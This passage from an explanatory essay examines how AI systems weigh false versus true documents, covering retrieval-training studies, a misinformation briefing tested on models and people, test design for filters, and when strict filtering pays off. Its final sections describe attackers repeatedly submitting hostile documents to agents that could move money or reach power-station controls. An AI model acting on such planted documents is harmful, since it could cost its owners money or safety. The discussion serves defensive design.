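The models could already answer most of the Reddit questions on their own, so relying slightly less on the documents helped a lot. Llama could answer only a third of the FreshQA questions on its own, and training lowered its accuracy with true documents by 21 points. Huang and colleagues' main score averages accuracy with true documents and accuracy with false ones, which assumes that half of all documents are false. By that score, training improved Llama's FreshQA result slightly, from 47.0% to 49.7%. If one document in ten were false, the same training would lower accuracy by about 17 points.

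### Whether a briefing on misinformation spreads doubt

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a briefing on how false claims persuade people. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and sorted the persuasion strategies used in them into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and to authority. The briefing described these strategies, how common they were and which ones tended to appear together, and included a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false.

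GPT-4o mini then rated 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its training cutoff on a scale from 1 to 7, while role-playing various American adults. With the briefing, its average rating rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for the true claims and fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for the false ones, so the briefing didn't simply make it more sceptical of all claims.

The briefing helped Gemini 2.5 Flash only when it came with the reminder. Without the reminder, it lowered Gemini's average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and didn't lower its rating of false ones, so it only added doubt about true claims, as the researchers had feared. With the reminder, Gemini rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had with no briefing.

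The results for people were weaker. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by an average of 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On unfamiliar topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 whichever briefing people received, so the full briefing did not make them more cynical.

These results are encouraging, but GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so a model might have learned to tell the two styles apart. The researchers also didn't choose the true claims for being hard to believe. The briefing would probably help little against a false withdrawal notice written in the dry language of a regulator, and it could count against an honest patient group, which may well appeal to fear.

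### How to test for both errors

The basic remedy is for developers to publish the share of true inputs that a filter rejects at the threshold they will actually use, as well as the number of attacks it stops. Most of the evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed left this share out. ECMWF's researchers listed rejection rates for each type of instrument under the old and new limits, and a similar table for documents could list rates by subject, language and kind of source. Somebody also has to check a random sample of the rejected items, because rejection rates alone don't show how many of those items were true.

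The test should contain surprising truths. One way to collect them is to take verified events from after a model's training cutoff and keep only those that several models rated improbable beforehand. This method would use the first reports of these events rather than later encyclopedia articles. Each report needs an equally surprising false counterpart in the same style, so that a filter can't pass by recognising the style. Some questions should have only one correct document among several outdated ones, because average accuracy can hide failures on these questions.

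The sample also has to be large enough. If a filter rejects none of 40 surprising truths, its real rate of false rejection could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such truths with no rejections.

Researchers should report separately how often a filter accepts false inputs and how often it rejects true ones, not only the average of the two. An operator can then weigh each error by the harm it would do in their own system and by their own estimate of how many inputs are false.

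### When strict filtering is worth the loss

Tolerance is safer in the weather and particle physics cases because nobody is trying to get false data past the filter. An attacker can study a filter and keep trying, so the error rate measured in a test doesn't show the full risk. If a filter misses 1% of hostile documents and an attacker submits 500 different ones, the probability that at least one gets through is more than 99%, assuming the attempts are independent. A stricter filter that misses 0.1% reduces this to about 39%. If one success could empty a bank account or give access to a power station's controls, it is reasonable to reject a great many honest documents to reduce that risk.

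Developers can train models for such cases too. Under the usual scoring, a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for declining, so guessing never lowers its score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead subtracts a penalty λ for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 99% for a penalty of 100. Models generally did best under penalties close to the one they had trained with, so a model trained for the power station would decline too many questions in a trivia quiz.

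Over 500 attempts, even the stricter filter in the example has more than a one-in-three chance of letting at least one through, so filtering can't be the only protection. Developers can also limit what an agent may do with anything it reads. For example, an agent that can't move money without confirmation from the bank's own records can still show its owner a strange message and say that nobody has verified it.
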